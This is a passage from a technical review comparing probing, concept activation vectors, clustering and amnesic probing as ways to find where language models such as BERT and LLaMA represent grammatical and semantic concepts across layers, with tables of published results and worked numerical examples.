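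Suppose the fixed vector leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech. A late layer, which has lost some of the word's identity but contains information from the context, also leaves 0.4 bits, so the baselined result is 0. If the two vectors together leave only 0.1 bits, the conditional result is 0.3 bits, all of it information from context that the baselined result misses.

With this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that part of speech remains accessible at deeper layers than plain probes had suggested. The decline that plain probes measure therefore occurs at least partly because information about the word's identity fades. Information about part of speech that depends on context, such as whether "love" is a verb in a given sentence, persists deeper into the network.

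### Decoder language models

Most current language models are decoders. In *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), Jin, Yu and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of nine decoders from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The nine tasks were yes-or-no questions about facts, emotions and reasoning, so "concept" here covers more than grammar. The paper's thesis is that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes in LLaMA-13B on six of the tasks.

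| Task | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 83% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in this country? | 48.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Is this film review positive? | 73.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Is this post hate speech? | 71.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Is this factual statement true? | 48.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| Questions that need several steps of inference | 56.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 69.3 |
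| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 47.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 |

Accuracy on the easier tasks plateaus by a quarter of the way through the network. The coin task becomes readable only around the middle, which supports the thesis, although "deeper" here means the middle layers rather than the last ones. Accuracy on the coin task then falls by 18 points. Its dataset has only 500 questions, so small differences mean little, but a fall this large is unlikely to be noise.

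Jin and colleagues mark each accuracy curve with a "jumping point", the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times the previous layer's, and a "converging point", where accuracy stops changing by more than 3%. Larger models in a family tended to converge at earlier layers on tasks where accuracy rose steeply, and they reached higher peak accuracy. Adding a meaningless string to the input, or storing each weight in 8 bits, delayed convergence to later layers.

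The paper's method of sorting concepts has two problems. First, it counts a task as easy partly because probes do well on it in early or middle layers, so the claim that easy concepts appear early is partly true by definition. The researchers did check difficulty separately by putting the questions to three language models, whose average accuracy ranged from 59% on the coin task to 94% on film reviews. Second, accuracy can stay the same while a probe's answers change. For a set of common-knowledge statements, accuracy in LLaMA-13B stayed near 75% from the first layer to the last, and the paper concludes that models understand this task in shallow layers. But the probe at the first layer answered "no" to almost everything, so its F1 score, which is low when a probe misses most of the "true" statements, was 0.03, compared with 0.52 in the middle layers.

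In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to newer decoders and to different points within each layer. They ran over 54,000 probes on nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, using 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. In the residual stream, moving the probe from the last layer to one at 60% depth changed average accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points. Placing it at the same depth but just after the normalisation step before the MLP raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the last layer.

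At that point in the layer, the best depth was consistently between 50% and 70% of the way through the network. Normalisation only rescales the vector, so it cannot add information about the text. The improvement must come either from putting the information in a form the probe can use more easily or from measuring the stream after the layer's attention step and before its MLP. Differences of two or three points between published curves could therefore come from where in the layer researchers took their measurements.

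Even two decoders of the same size can show opposite trends across their layers. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, trained probes to tell idiomatic sentences from literal ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose to 97.5% in layers 12 through 16, the final layer. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell almost to chance by the last layer.

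This contrast is weak evidence about idioms. The study used only 40 sentences, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. At the input, a probe has access only to the words, so 85% accuracy there means that the idiomatic and literal sentences differed in vocabulary. The probes also used only the 15 activations per layer that contributed most to the overall variation between sentences. In Gemma, the distance between the average idiomatic and the average literal sentence grew until the second-to-last set of activations, so the distinction may have moved to activations or combinations of activations that the probe could not use.

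### Early, middle and late concepts

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that layer studies differ in what they take as their unit, from a probe's target to a similarity between layers or a geometric quantity. With that caution, the probing results suggest these locations:

| Concept | Where it is most readable | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| A word's usual part of speech | Early, mostly at the input | The part that depends on context lasts into deeper layers |
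| Phrases | Lower layers of BERT | In GPT-2, they develop alongside clause structure |
| Syntax in general | Middle | Studies define "middle" differently |
| Types of name | Early or late | Depends on whether the measure gives more weight to easy or hard cases |
| Semantic roles and coreference | Later than syntax in BERT | The order holds only on average |
| Sentiment | From about a quarter of the way to the end in LLaMA-13B | The test reviews were clearly positive or negative |
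| Multi-step inference | Middle, with a fall afterwards | Few questions in one of the two tasks |

Almost no grammatical concept is most readable in the last layer. In image and game networks, concepts that matter to the output tended to stay readable to the end, which could also explain why grammatical concepts become less readable here. A decoder's final layer has to produce the next token, and the current token's part of speech is useful for that but no longer the most important information. If this explanation is correct, the next token's part of speech should become more readable in the layers where the current token's becomes less so.

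The rows on grammar come mostly from BERT and those on sentiment and inference from decoders, so it is unclear how much of the difference between them is due to the concept and how much to the model. Graichen and colleagues found hardly any pure probing studies of decoders. The number of probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, before researchers had repeated the classic grammatical tests on the models that replaced them.

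## Linguistic concepts measured by concept-based methods, compared with probing

The classifier behind a CAV is a linear probe. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* uses the weight vectors of its concept probes as CAVs. A CAV study and a probing study that used the same model, layer, examples and fitting procedure would therefore get the same accuracy. If the two kinds of study disagree about a linguistic concept, the researchers must have done something differently.

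### Two sets of habits

Lee and colleagues see the number of labels as the main difference, but other habits differ too:

| | Typical CAV study of text | Typical probing study |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One concept against random text | Many labels at once |
| Unit | Whole texts | Often single words |
| Training examples | Tens or hundreds | Thousands or more |
| Main result | TCAV score, with accuracy as a check | Accuracy |

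According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), most probing studies report only accuracy and discard the probe's weights, which CAV studies keep.

The weights of a many-label probe cannot simply replace a CAV, though. Such a probe learns one weight vector per label and predicts the label with the highest score. Adding the same vector to every label's weights changes all the scores by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. Unless training penalises large weights, the vector for "noun" therefore has no fixed direction. Adding a shared vector doesn't affect the difference between the "noun" and "verb" vectors, which is effectively a relative CAV for nouns against verbs.

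Random negative examples also work less well for text than for images, because many random sentences are in the past tense, while few random photographs show stripes. If 40% of the random sentences are in the past tense, a perfect past-tense classifier would score only 80% on a test with equal numbers of past-tense and random sentences, because that 40% would be labelled as lacking the concept. The test fails for "noun", since nearly every sentence contains one. Past-tense sentences among the negatives shorten the difference of means without changing its direction, so a CAV can be sound even when its accuracy is low.

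### What pooling and sample size do to accuracy

A classifier for whole texts needs one vector per text, but a transformer produces one per token. Researchers pool the token vectors by taking the first or last one, averaging them all, or keeping the largest value in each dimension across tokens. The choice of pooling method can greatly change the classifier's accuracy at a given layer.

Suppose that one activation at a sentence's verb is on average three standard deviations higher in the past tense than in the present. A threshold halfway between the two means is 1.5 standard deviations from each, which gives an accuracy of 93%. Now average the activation over a ten-word sentence in which the other nine words contain only independent noise. The distance between the means shrinks to a tenth, or 0.3, while the noise shrinks only to 1/√10, or 0.32. The means are now 0.95 standard deviations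 apart, and accuracy falls to 68%. In general, for a distance of *d* standard deviations at one of *n* words,

accuracy after averaging = Φ(*d* / 2√*n*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The layer has lost nothing, because a probe at the verb is still right 93% of the time. Keeping the largest of the ten values instead of the average would give about 84%.

Averaging over words can also make accuracy rise with depth. If attention copies the tense to two more words by a later layer, three of the ten words carry it and accuracy after averaging rises to 92%. The accuracy of a word-level probe at the verb would stay at 93% throughout, so researchers using that probe would report little change, while those who average would report that tense becomes much easier to read with depth.

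The number of examples matters about as much. BERT has 768 activations per token, so 50 sentences of each kind are too few to pin down the right direction. If every activation has independent noise of the same size, the difference of means computed from *N* examples of each kind has an accuracy of roughly

Φ(*d*² / (2√(*d*² + 2 × 768/*N*)))

For the example above, this gives:

| | Unlimited examples | 50 examples of each kind |
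|---|---|---|
| Vector of the verb | 93% | 76% |
| Average over ten words | 68% | 53% |

A typical probing study would be near the top left and a typical CAV study near the bottom right. The first would conclude that the layer represents tense well, and the second that the layer barely represents tense. In real models, noise is neither independent nor equal across activations, so the size of the gap will differ.

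Averaging does not always hurt. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) compared it with using the first token's vector in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers share the same weights. The probes had to detect, for example, whether two neighbouring words or two clauses had been swapped. Averaging was generally more accurate. A swap affects the vectors of several words, and the first token's vector contains that information only if the model has combined it there. RoBERTa's training includes no task about whole sentences, and its first token was particularly uninformative about swapped clauses.

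Some recent probing studies also pool, so pooling does not strictly separate the two kinds of study. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages over all tokens at every layer. It then summarises each accuracy curve by its peak and its "center of mass", the average layer number weighted by accuracy. The second measure is rather insensitive to how accuracy changes across layers. If accuracy for a yes-or-no concept climbed steadily from 50% at the first of 13 layers to 100% at the last, it would be 56% of the way through the model, compared with 50% for a flat curve.

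### TCAV on text classifiers

Researchers have mostly applied TCAV to images. The most detailed text example here is *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), which examines how sentiment influences the scores of a publicly available RoBERTa toxicity classifier. The classifier was trained on about 1.8 million online comments and scores each comment for general toxicity and for subtypes such as insults and threats.

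They defined five levels of sentiment, each with 100 adjectives that people had rated for pleasantness, and put each adjective into the sentence "They are …" so that only the adjective varied. By contrast, the positive phrases in Captum's film-review example consist largely of full stops around a word or two, while the neutral phrases are lines of poetry, so a classifier could separate them by punctuation alone.

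Nejadgholi and colleagues computed a CAV by averaging the first-token vectors of 50 randomly chosen sentences for a concept, without using negative examples. They repeated this 100 times and computed the TCAV scores on 1,000 random tweets. The table shows average scores for three of the labels. "Profanity" is a control concept with a swear word in place of the adjective, and "random" is a set of unrelated tweets.

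| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Profanity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of 0 are hard to interpret because the random concept also scores 0 for every label, while an ordinary CAV trained on random examples should score about 0.5. This is probably because there is no negative set. Without one, an average of concept vectors includes whatever all texts have in common, and a step in that shared direction apparently lowers the logits. Suppose the shared part contributes −1 to the sensitivity, and the sentiment itself adds 0 for neutral sentences, 1.1 for negative ones and 1.5 for very negative ones. The totals are −1, 0.1 and 0.5, so neutral sentiment scores 0 although it has no effect of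 its own. A score of 0 for positive sentiment therefore does not mean that praise makes a comment seem less toxic. The high scores are more convincing because the concept's own effect had to outweigh the shared part.

A direct check supports them. When the researchers added the sentences to random tweets, the average probability of toxicity rose by 0.22 for very negative sentences and 0.12 for negative ones, but by at most 0.01 for the other three levels. A concept that mixed very negative and very positive sentences raised the probability by 0.11, nearly as much as the negative sentences, yet its TCAV score was only 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that TCAV recognises only coherent concepts, but averaging may be a simpler explanation. In the example above, mixing halves the contribution of very negative sentiment to 0.75, which is too little to outweigh the −1.

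The most useful result came from sentences that named a group of people. Even very positive statements about Muslims, gay people and Black people had high scores for toxicity and insult, as did neutral statements about these and several other groups. For disabled people, the classifier lost its sensitivity to negative statements. A sentiment probe would not reveal these differences, since it could be equally accurate for sentences about every group.

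These scores cannot show a trend with depth because Nejadgholi and colleagues used only the encoder's final output. Captum's example compares two "layers", but they are parallel sets of filters applied to the same input, four or five words at a time. Of the TCAV studies covered here, only the test of E-TCAV on RoBERTa compares scores at different depths of a language model, and it covers the last few layers and three concepts close to the output labels.

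### Concepts found by clustering

In clustering, the researcher first groups the activations without labels and only then checks which human concepts the groups match. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took about 210,000 words from news text, recorded their vectors at each layer and grouped each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that least increases the spread within clusters.

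Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 87% of them meaningful. Many were more specific than any standard label. For example, decimal numbers formed separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, while a part-of-speech probe would use a single label for both.

To compare layers, the researchers matched clusters automatically with existing labels. A cluster matches a concept if at least 90% of its words have that label. The number of matches changed with depth as follows:

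| Kind of concept | Where BERT has the most matching clusters |
|---|---|
| Shared letter sequences, such as "ome" | At the input, with steadily fewer afterwards |
| Suffixes, such as "-ful" | Lower-middle layers, followed by a drop |
| Groups of related meanings from dictionaries | At the input, with a fall after the middle |
| Parts of speech, phrases and other grammatical categories | Middle and upper layers |
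| Capital letters | Increasing towards the output |
| First word of a sentence | Last layers only |

Dalvi and colleagues attribute the letter clusters in early layers to the way BERT splits rare words into pieces. Suffix clusters may persist into later layers than clusters of other letter sequences because suffixes contain grammatical information, such as whether a word is an adjective.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) automated the procedure as ConceptX and applied it to seven 12-layer models. Depending on the model, between 44% and 72% of clusters matched a human concept. In most models, clusters based on spelling or dictionary meaning were most common in the early layers, and grammatical clusters were most common around layers 8 to 10. In ALBERT, the mix of clusters varied much less across layers, presumably because its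 layers share their weights. XLNet and a multilingual version of BERT lost many grammatical clusters in the last layers, while the English BERT models kept most of theirs.

The clusters agree fairly well with probes on syntax. Sajjad and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes for phrases and grammatical categories were most accurate at layers 7 and 8. The two methods seem to contradict each other on parts of speech. A probe can already label 89% of words correctly at BERT's input, but Dalvi and colleagues found very few part-of-speech clusters there.

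Part of the explanation is that the studies used different words. Dalvi and colleagues left out function words such as "the", which are the easiest to label. More importantly, clusters show which properties account for the largest distances between vectors, whereas a probe can find a property that accounts for very little of the distance. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 2 for nouns and −2 for verbs, and the second is 1 for words with a positive meaning and −1 for words with a negative meaning. The four kinds of word sit at the corners of a rectangle. If the algorithm stops at two clusters, it merges along the short sides and returns one cluster of nouns and one of verbs. Neither cluster matches "positive", although a linear probe can classify words as positive or negative without error.

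BERT adds information about position to each word's vector at the input, so a probe could presumably recognise the first word of a sentence there. But Dalvi and colleagues found no cluster of first words at that layer.

The number of matching clusters also depends on the labels. In BERT's last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, and merging the labels into nine broad classes raised this to about 50%. The number of clusters could also matter. With four clusters, the example above would return all four corners, each matching both properties. In practice, Sajjad and colleagues found similar trends with different numbers of clusters.

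In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied individual units (channels) in convolutional networks that read text letter by letter. For each unit, they took the ten sentences that activated it most and split them into phrases, words and parts of words. They repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence, and assigned the unit the three pieces that activated it most when repeated. The lowest layer responded mainly to words and parts of words, while later layers responded to more phrases.

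Much of that rise results from the network's design, because a filter in the lowest layer covers too few letters to span a long phrase. The later part of the trend is more informative. In translation networks with 15 layers, the mix of concepts changed up to about the fifth layer and then stayed nearly the same. When Na and colleagues trained new networks of different depths, translation quality also stopped improving at about six layers. More frequent concepts occupied more units, with a correlation of 0.73 in the last layer of a network that sorts news by topic.

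### Before and after fine-tuning

Researchers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on labelled examples. They can then compare the same layers before and after the output changes.

*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) used clusters to compare BERT, ALBERT and the multilingual model XLM-R before and after fine-tuning on sentiment, hate speech and inference between sentences. Clusters for parts of speech occurred throughout the layers before fine-tuning, but only in the lower and middle layers afterwards. Across all layers of the BERT model tuned for sentiment, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 17.6% to 11.2%. In ALBERT, the grammatical clusters nearly disappeared beyond the first two layers.

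In the upper layers, new clusters replaced the earlier ones, each made up almost entirely of words from either positive or negative reviews. In the ALBERT model tuned to detect hate speech, putting a word from a toxic cluster in front of a harmless text changed the prediction in up to 91.5% of cases.

Probes found a smaller effect of fine-tuning on BERT. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to answer questions, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and to identify the grammatical links between words. The probes' score for identifying parts of speech was 97.5 before fine-tuning and fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The score was 9 points below 97.5 at the input and nearly 14 points below it in a model with random weights. They found no "catastrophic forgetting" of grammar, and most of the changes were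 in the top layers.

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) trained linear probes at each layer of BERT and two more models, RoBERTa and XLNet. In BERT, the probes could still fully recover part of speech and phrase structure up to layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall at layer 5 and eventually dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet. The mild result for BERT therefore does not hold for language models in general.

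The drop also depended on the task. Grammar remained readable in the upper layers after tuning on three tasks but faded after tuning on three others. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three rely more on grammar. The amount of training data may also explain the difference, since the tasks that preserved grammar have only a few thousand training examples each, while the others have tens or hundreds of thousands. A later clustering paper by Durrani and colleagues cites work which found that the size of the tuning dataset affects probing results.

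Pooling makes the results even harder to interpret. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned three models either to judge whether sentences are grammatical or to classify sentiment. The table shows, in percentage points, how fine-tuning changed the accuracy of probes on layers 7 to 12 at detecting swapped words.

| Model | Grammaticality, first token | Grammaticality, average | Sentiment, first token | Sentiment, average |
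|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Fine-tuning on grammaticality judgments seems to teach the models about word order, but most of the gain disappears when the probe uses the average of the token vectors instead of the first token's vector. Fine-tuning feeds the first token's vector to the new output layer, so it probably moved existing information into that vector. Mosbach and colleagues warn against interpreting such changes as knowledge gained or lost. The losses after fine-tuning for sentiment shrink less with averaging, so they are better evidence that the information became harder for probes to read.

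The clustering and probing results for BERT can both be correct. In the example with nouns and verbs, suppose that tuning for sentiment stretches the second activation from ±1 to ±5 and leaves the first unchanged. One cluster now contains the positive words and the other the negative words, with nouns and verbs mixed in each, yet a probe can still predict part of speech as accurately as before. The choice of text probably adds to the difference. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's vectors much more for sentences from the task's own data than for sentences from Wikipedia. Their probes used other collections of text, while the clustering study used the task's training data.

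These studies also come close to training one network towards different labels and comparing what happens to a concept, an experiment missing from the work on images. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT once for sentiment and once for parts of speech. In the last layers, under 5% of the clusters matched a part of speech in the sentiment model and over 80% did in the part-of-speech model, compared with at most 23% in any layer before fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues saw a smaller shift in the same direction. After fine-tuning for grammatical links, the score for phrases rose by 4.4 points, while the score for relations between things fell by 2.5.

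Both results support the idea that concepts stay prominent or readable near the output when the output depends on them. However, the 80% figure is partly guaranteed, because the tuned model's labels were the same concepts the researchers then looked for. A stricter test would tune the model on a task that requires parts of speech without using them as labels.

### The nearest comparison, and the one that is missing

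Lee and colleagues listed the empirical comparison of concept methods as future work. A search found no study that runs TCAV and probes on the same language model, with the same labels and at the same layers.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) is the closest study. It used four current decoder models with 8 to 31 billion parameters to detect whether sentences from company reports and news concern environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. It compared linear probes with concept vectors from a "Recursive Feature Machine", which trains a non-linear predictor on the activations and finds the directions in which its output changes most. A linear predictor has only one such direction, its own weight vector, so these concept vectors generalise CAVs.

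The probes were more accurate in every comparison, though by very different margins. On environmental sentences, the probe for Qwen-3-8B reached 95.1%, compared with 84.4% for the average of the top five concept vectors. For the larger Qwen-3-14B, the figures were 94.3% and 93.8%. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because the probe learns a weight for each layer, while the concept-vector score weights all layers equally. The two methods also used different prompts in most cases, although for governance the probe was still more accurate in nearly every test with identical prompts.

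Hazenoot and colleagues also built artificial paragraphs with a known number of sentences on the topic. The probe's score with averaging over tokens followed that number better than the concept-vector score did. Averaging is a poor way to detect a single word because it dilutes the signal, but the dilution helps here because it makes the score reflect how much of the text is about the concept. The study has no TCAV scores and combines the layers, so its results cannot be used to compare trends with depth. The topics are also easy to recognise from vocabulary. For governance, a classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 85.6%, against 86.4% for the best probe.

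A direct comparison would not be hard to run. BERT can fill the blank in "The keys to the cabinet … on the table", and the difference between its logits for "are" and "is" provides an output that should depend on whether the subject is plural. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect several thousand such sentences, half with a plural subject, and vary the number of the second noun independently.
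2. At every layer, record the vector at the subject and the vector at the blank.
3. Fit one linear classifier for each layer and position. Its accuracy on new sentences is the probing result, and its weight vector is the CAV.
4. Compute TCAV scores for the difference between the two logits on new sentences, moving only the vector at the chosen position.
5. Repeat the experiment with 50 examples, with random text as negatives, with averaging over words and with the difference of means, changing one thing at a time.

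The probe and the CAV have the same accuracy in step 3 by construction, so step 5 would show how much each habit contributes to the gap between the two literatures. For averaged vectors, the researcher would have to move every word's vector along the CAV at once, and the sensitivity would be the sum of each word's sensitivity.

TCAV scores could differ from probe accuracy even with every experimental practice held constant. At the subject, a probe should detect grammatical number at the input, because the word itself shows it, and probably at most later layers too. But at the last layer, BERT computes its answer only from the vector at the blank, so moving the subject's vector has no effect and the TCAV score is exactly 0. At the blank, number should be undetectable at the input and become detectable once attention has moved it there. If the TCAV score at the blank became consistently high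 at the same layer, probe accuracy would be a fair guide to this concept's influence on the answer. A gap of several layers would mean that number is detectable before, or after, the layers at which moving the vector towards "plural" favours "are".

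## Whether the network uses the concept information it carries

A probe on BERT's activations for the word "keys" can detect at every layer that the subject is plural, but BERT may not use that information at some layers when it predicts "are" or "is". Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, assume that information must be detectable for BERT to use it, but that detecting it doesn't show that BERT uses it. They therefore test for use by changing the activations.

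### What a small push can miss

A TCAV score also reflects a change to the activations, but an infinitely small one. Suppose a zebra logit rises from 0 to 5 as a stripe activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 5. If zebra photographs have a stripe activation of 3, a small step along the CAV leaves the logit at 5, so the TCAV score is 0, although setting the stripe activation to 0 would lower the logit to 0. A high score can also mislead, for example if the CAV includes a correlated concept, so the score is only partial evidence that the network uses the concept.

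Larger pushes along a probe's direction can also fail to change the output. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six decoders from the Pythia family at eight stages of training. From the first stage on, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly. Xun then moved the activations one unit along the probe's weight vector. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the effect on the model's answer was indistinguishable from that of equally large random pushes. In four others, all early in training, the push made the answer worse. The activations' natural size along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold with training and scale, which made one unit a rather small step, but the stronger pushes Xun tested had no clear effect either. The models may still have used the variable, because a classifier's weight vector need not be the concept's own direction.

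### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from BERT's activations and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single weight vector *w*, the new activations are *a*′ = *a* − (*w* · *a* / *w* · *w*) *w*, which makes *w* · *a*′ zero for every word.
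3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until the classifier does no better than about one point above always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of BERT and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions instead.
6. As a second control, supply the true labels alongside the altered activations and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage.

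The first three steps are an existing method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In the first experiment, Elazar and colleagues applied it to BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. In this setup, BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly when nothing is removed.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
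|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the first four properties for word prediction but does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. A probe can identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not make word prediction worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal was only about 0.09. With six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result does not rule out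 a moderate link. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a probe can detect a property that is irrelevant to the output.

The sizes of the drops are hard to compare. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions leaves very little information of any kind, and random removal did almost as much damage as removing dependency labels. Ranking the six properties by damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues therefore decline to rank the properties by importance.

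In another version of the test, the word was hidden, so BERT had to infer it from context. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, compared with 55% after random removal. Accuracy fell most for function words, from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. This makes sense because knowing that a word is a determiner narrows the candidates far more than knowing that it is a noun. For dependency labels, targeted and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so we can't tell from that test whether BERT uses them.

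### Effects at different layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at earlier layers and let the remaining layers run as usual. The layers where removal hurt performance most often differed from those where a probe detects the property most accurately.

| Property and setting | Where a probe reads it | Where removal does the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech, visible word | Above 80% accuracy at every layer | Layer 11, a loss of 41 points |
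| Broad part of speech, hidden word | Accurately only towards the last layers | Around layer 3, and at layer 12 |

For visible words, this result differs from the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues proposed, which places part of speech in the early layers. However, the pipeline describes where the property becomes readable, not where the network uses it. For hidden words, removing information about where a phrase starts had its largest effect at layers 5 and 7, and removing information about where it ends, at layer 6. BERT may therefore process phrase boundaries in the middle layers and no longer need them in the final layers.

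The effects measured at early layers may understate how much the network uses the information, however, because later layers can restore what the researcher removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased the part of speech of visible words at any of the first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. BERT can probably work out the part of speech again from the word's identity. Removal in the second half of the network lowered later probes' accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The peak at layer 11 could thus partly reflect having fewer layers left to restore the information. For hidden words, by contrast, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy after removal at layer 2, little better than the 32% for guessing.

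Layers where probes do equally well can still differ in their effect on the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, a 2026 paper on models trained with both images and text, reports such differences in Chameleon-7B, although probes that used the whole activation vector did equally well at all layers. Changing a single direction at layer 5 had a clear effect on the output. In another model, BAGEL, probes could read the information at layers 21 to 26, but changing one direction or 16 directions did not produce the intended effect.

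### Collateral damage

An ideal intervention would remove all of the concept and nothing else. If the classifier for "horse" relies on grass, the researcher would remove information about grass instead. The second control in amnesic probing offers only a little protection. BERT reached 97%, above its original 94%, when it was given true labels for broad parts of speech and its output layer was retrained. The labels must have provided extra help, which could hide damage to other information.

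Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler removal methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label. Each direction runs from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label, so it is a difference-of-means CAV. LEACE, a related method, is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the labels. The table shows BERT's word accuracy on visible words after each kind of removal.

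| Method | Dependency labels | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random control for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random controls for mean projection and LEACE | About 94% | About 94% | About 94% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so by the method's own rule there was no longer any evidence that BERT used them. The two gentler methods, which removed at most 45 directions, found an effect for all three. The original conclusion about these properties still holds, but the effects are far smaller. Removing broad parts of speech lowers performance by 4 to 7 points, compared with 32 in the first experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, although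 they note that repeated runs gave similar results.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both sides of the problem. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the intended property, and selectivity is how little it changes others. Their test case was verb agreement in BERT, for example in "the boy with the keys … the door". The intended property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other was the number of the nearby noun, "keys". Separate probes, trained on data in which the two properties were independent, checked the altered activations. The overall reliability is the harmonic mean:

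reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 would score 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6. No method was reliable at every layer. Linear interventions worked better in later layers and non-linear ones in early and middle layers, so a researcher who uses one method throughout could mistake a change in its reliability for a change in the concept's importance. Methods that replaced "singular" with "plural" were much more reliable than those that tried to erase grammatical number. Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable methods had a greater effect on the model's answers.

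Altered activations may also be unlike any that the network produces by itself, and its response to them then reveals little about how it normally works. One remedy is to copy in activations from another real input. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses both methods on models that answer questions about speech. Information about tone of voice could be read from a late layer, but the answers expressed only part of it. Shifting the activations from one class average towards the other changed the answers, and so did copying activations from another recording. The models could therefore respond to the information but gave it too little weight. Even copied activations may combine with the rest of the new input in a way that the network would not produce by itself.

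### Redundant copies

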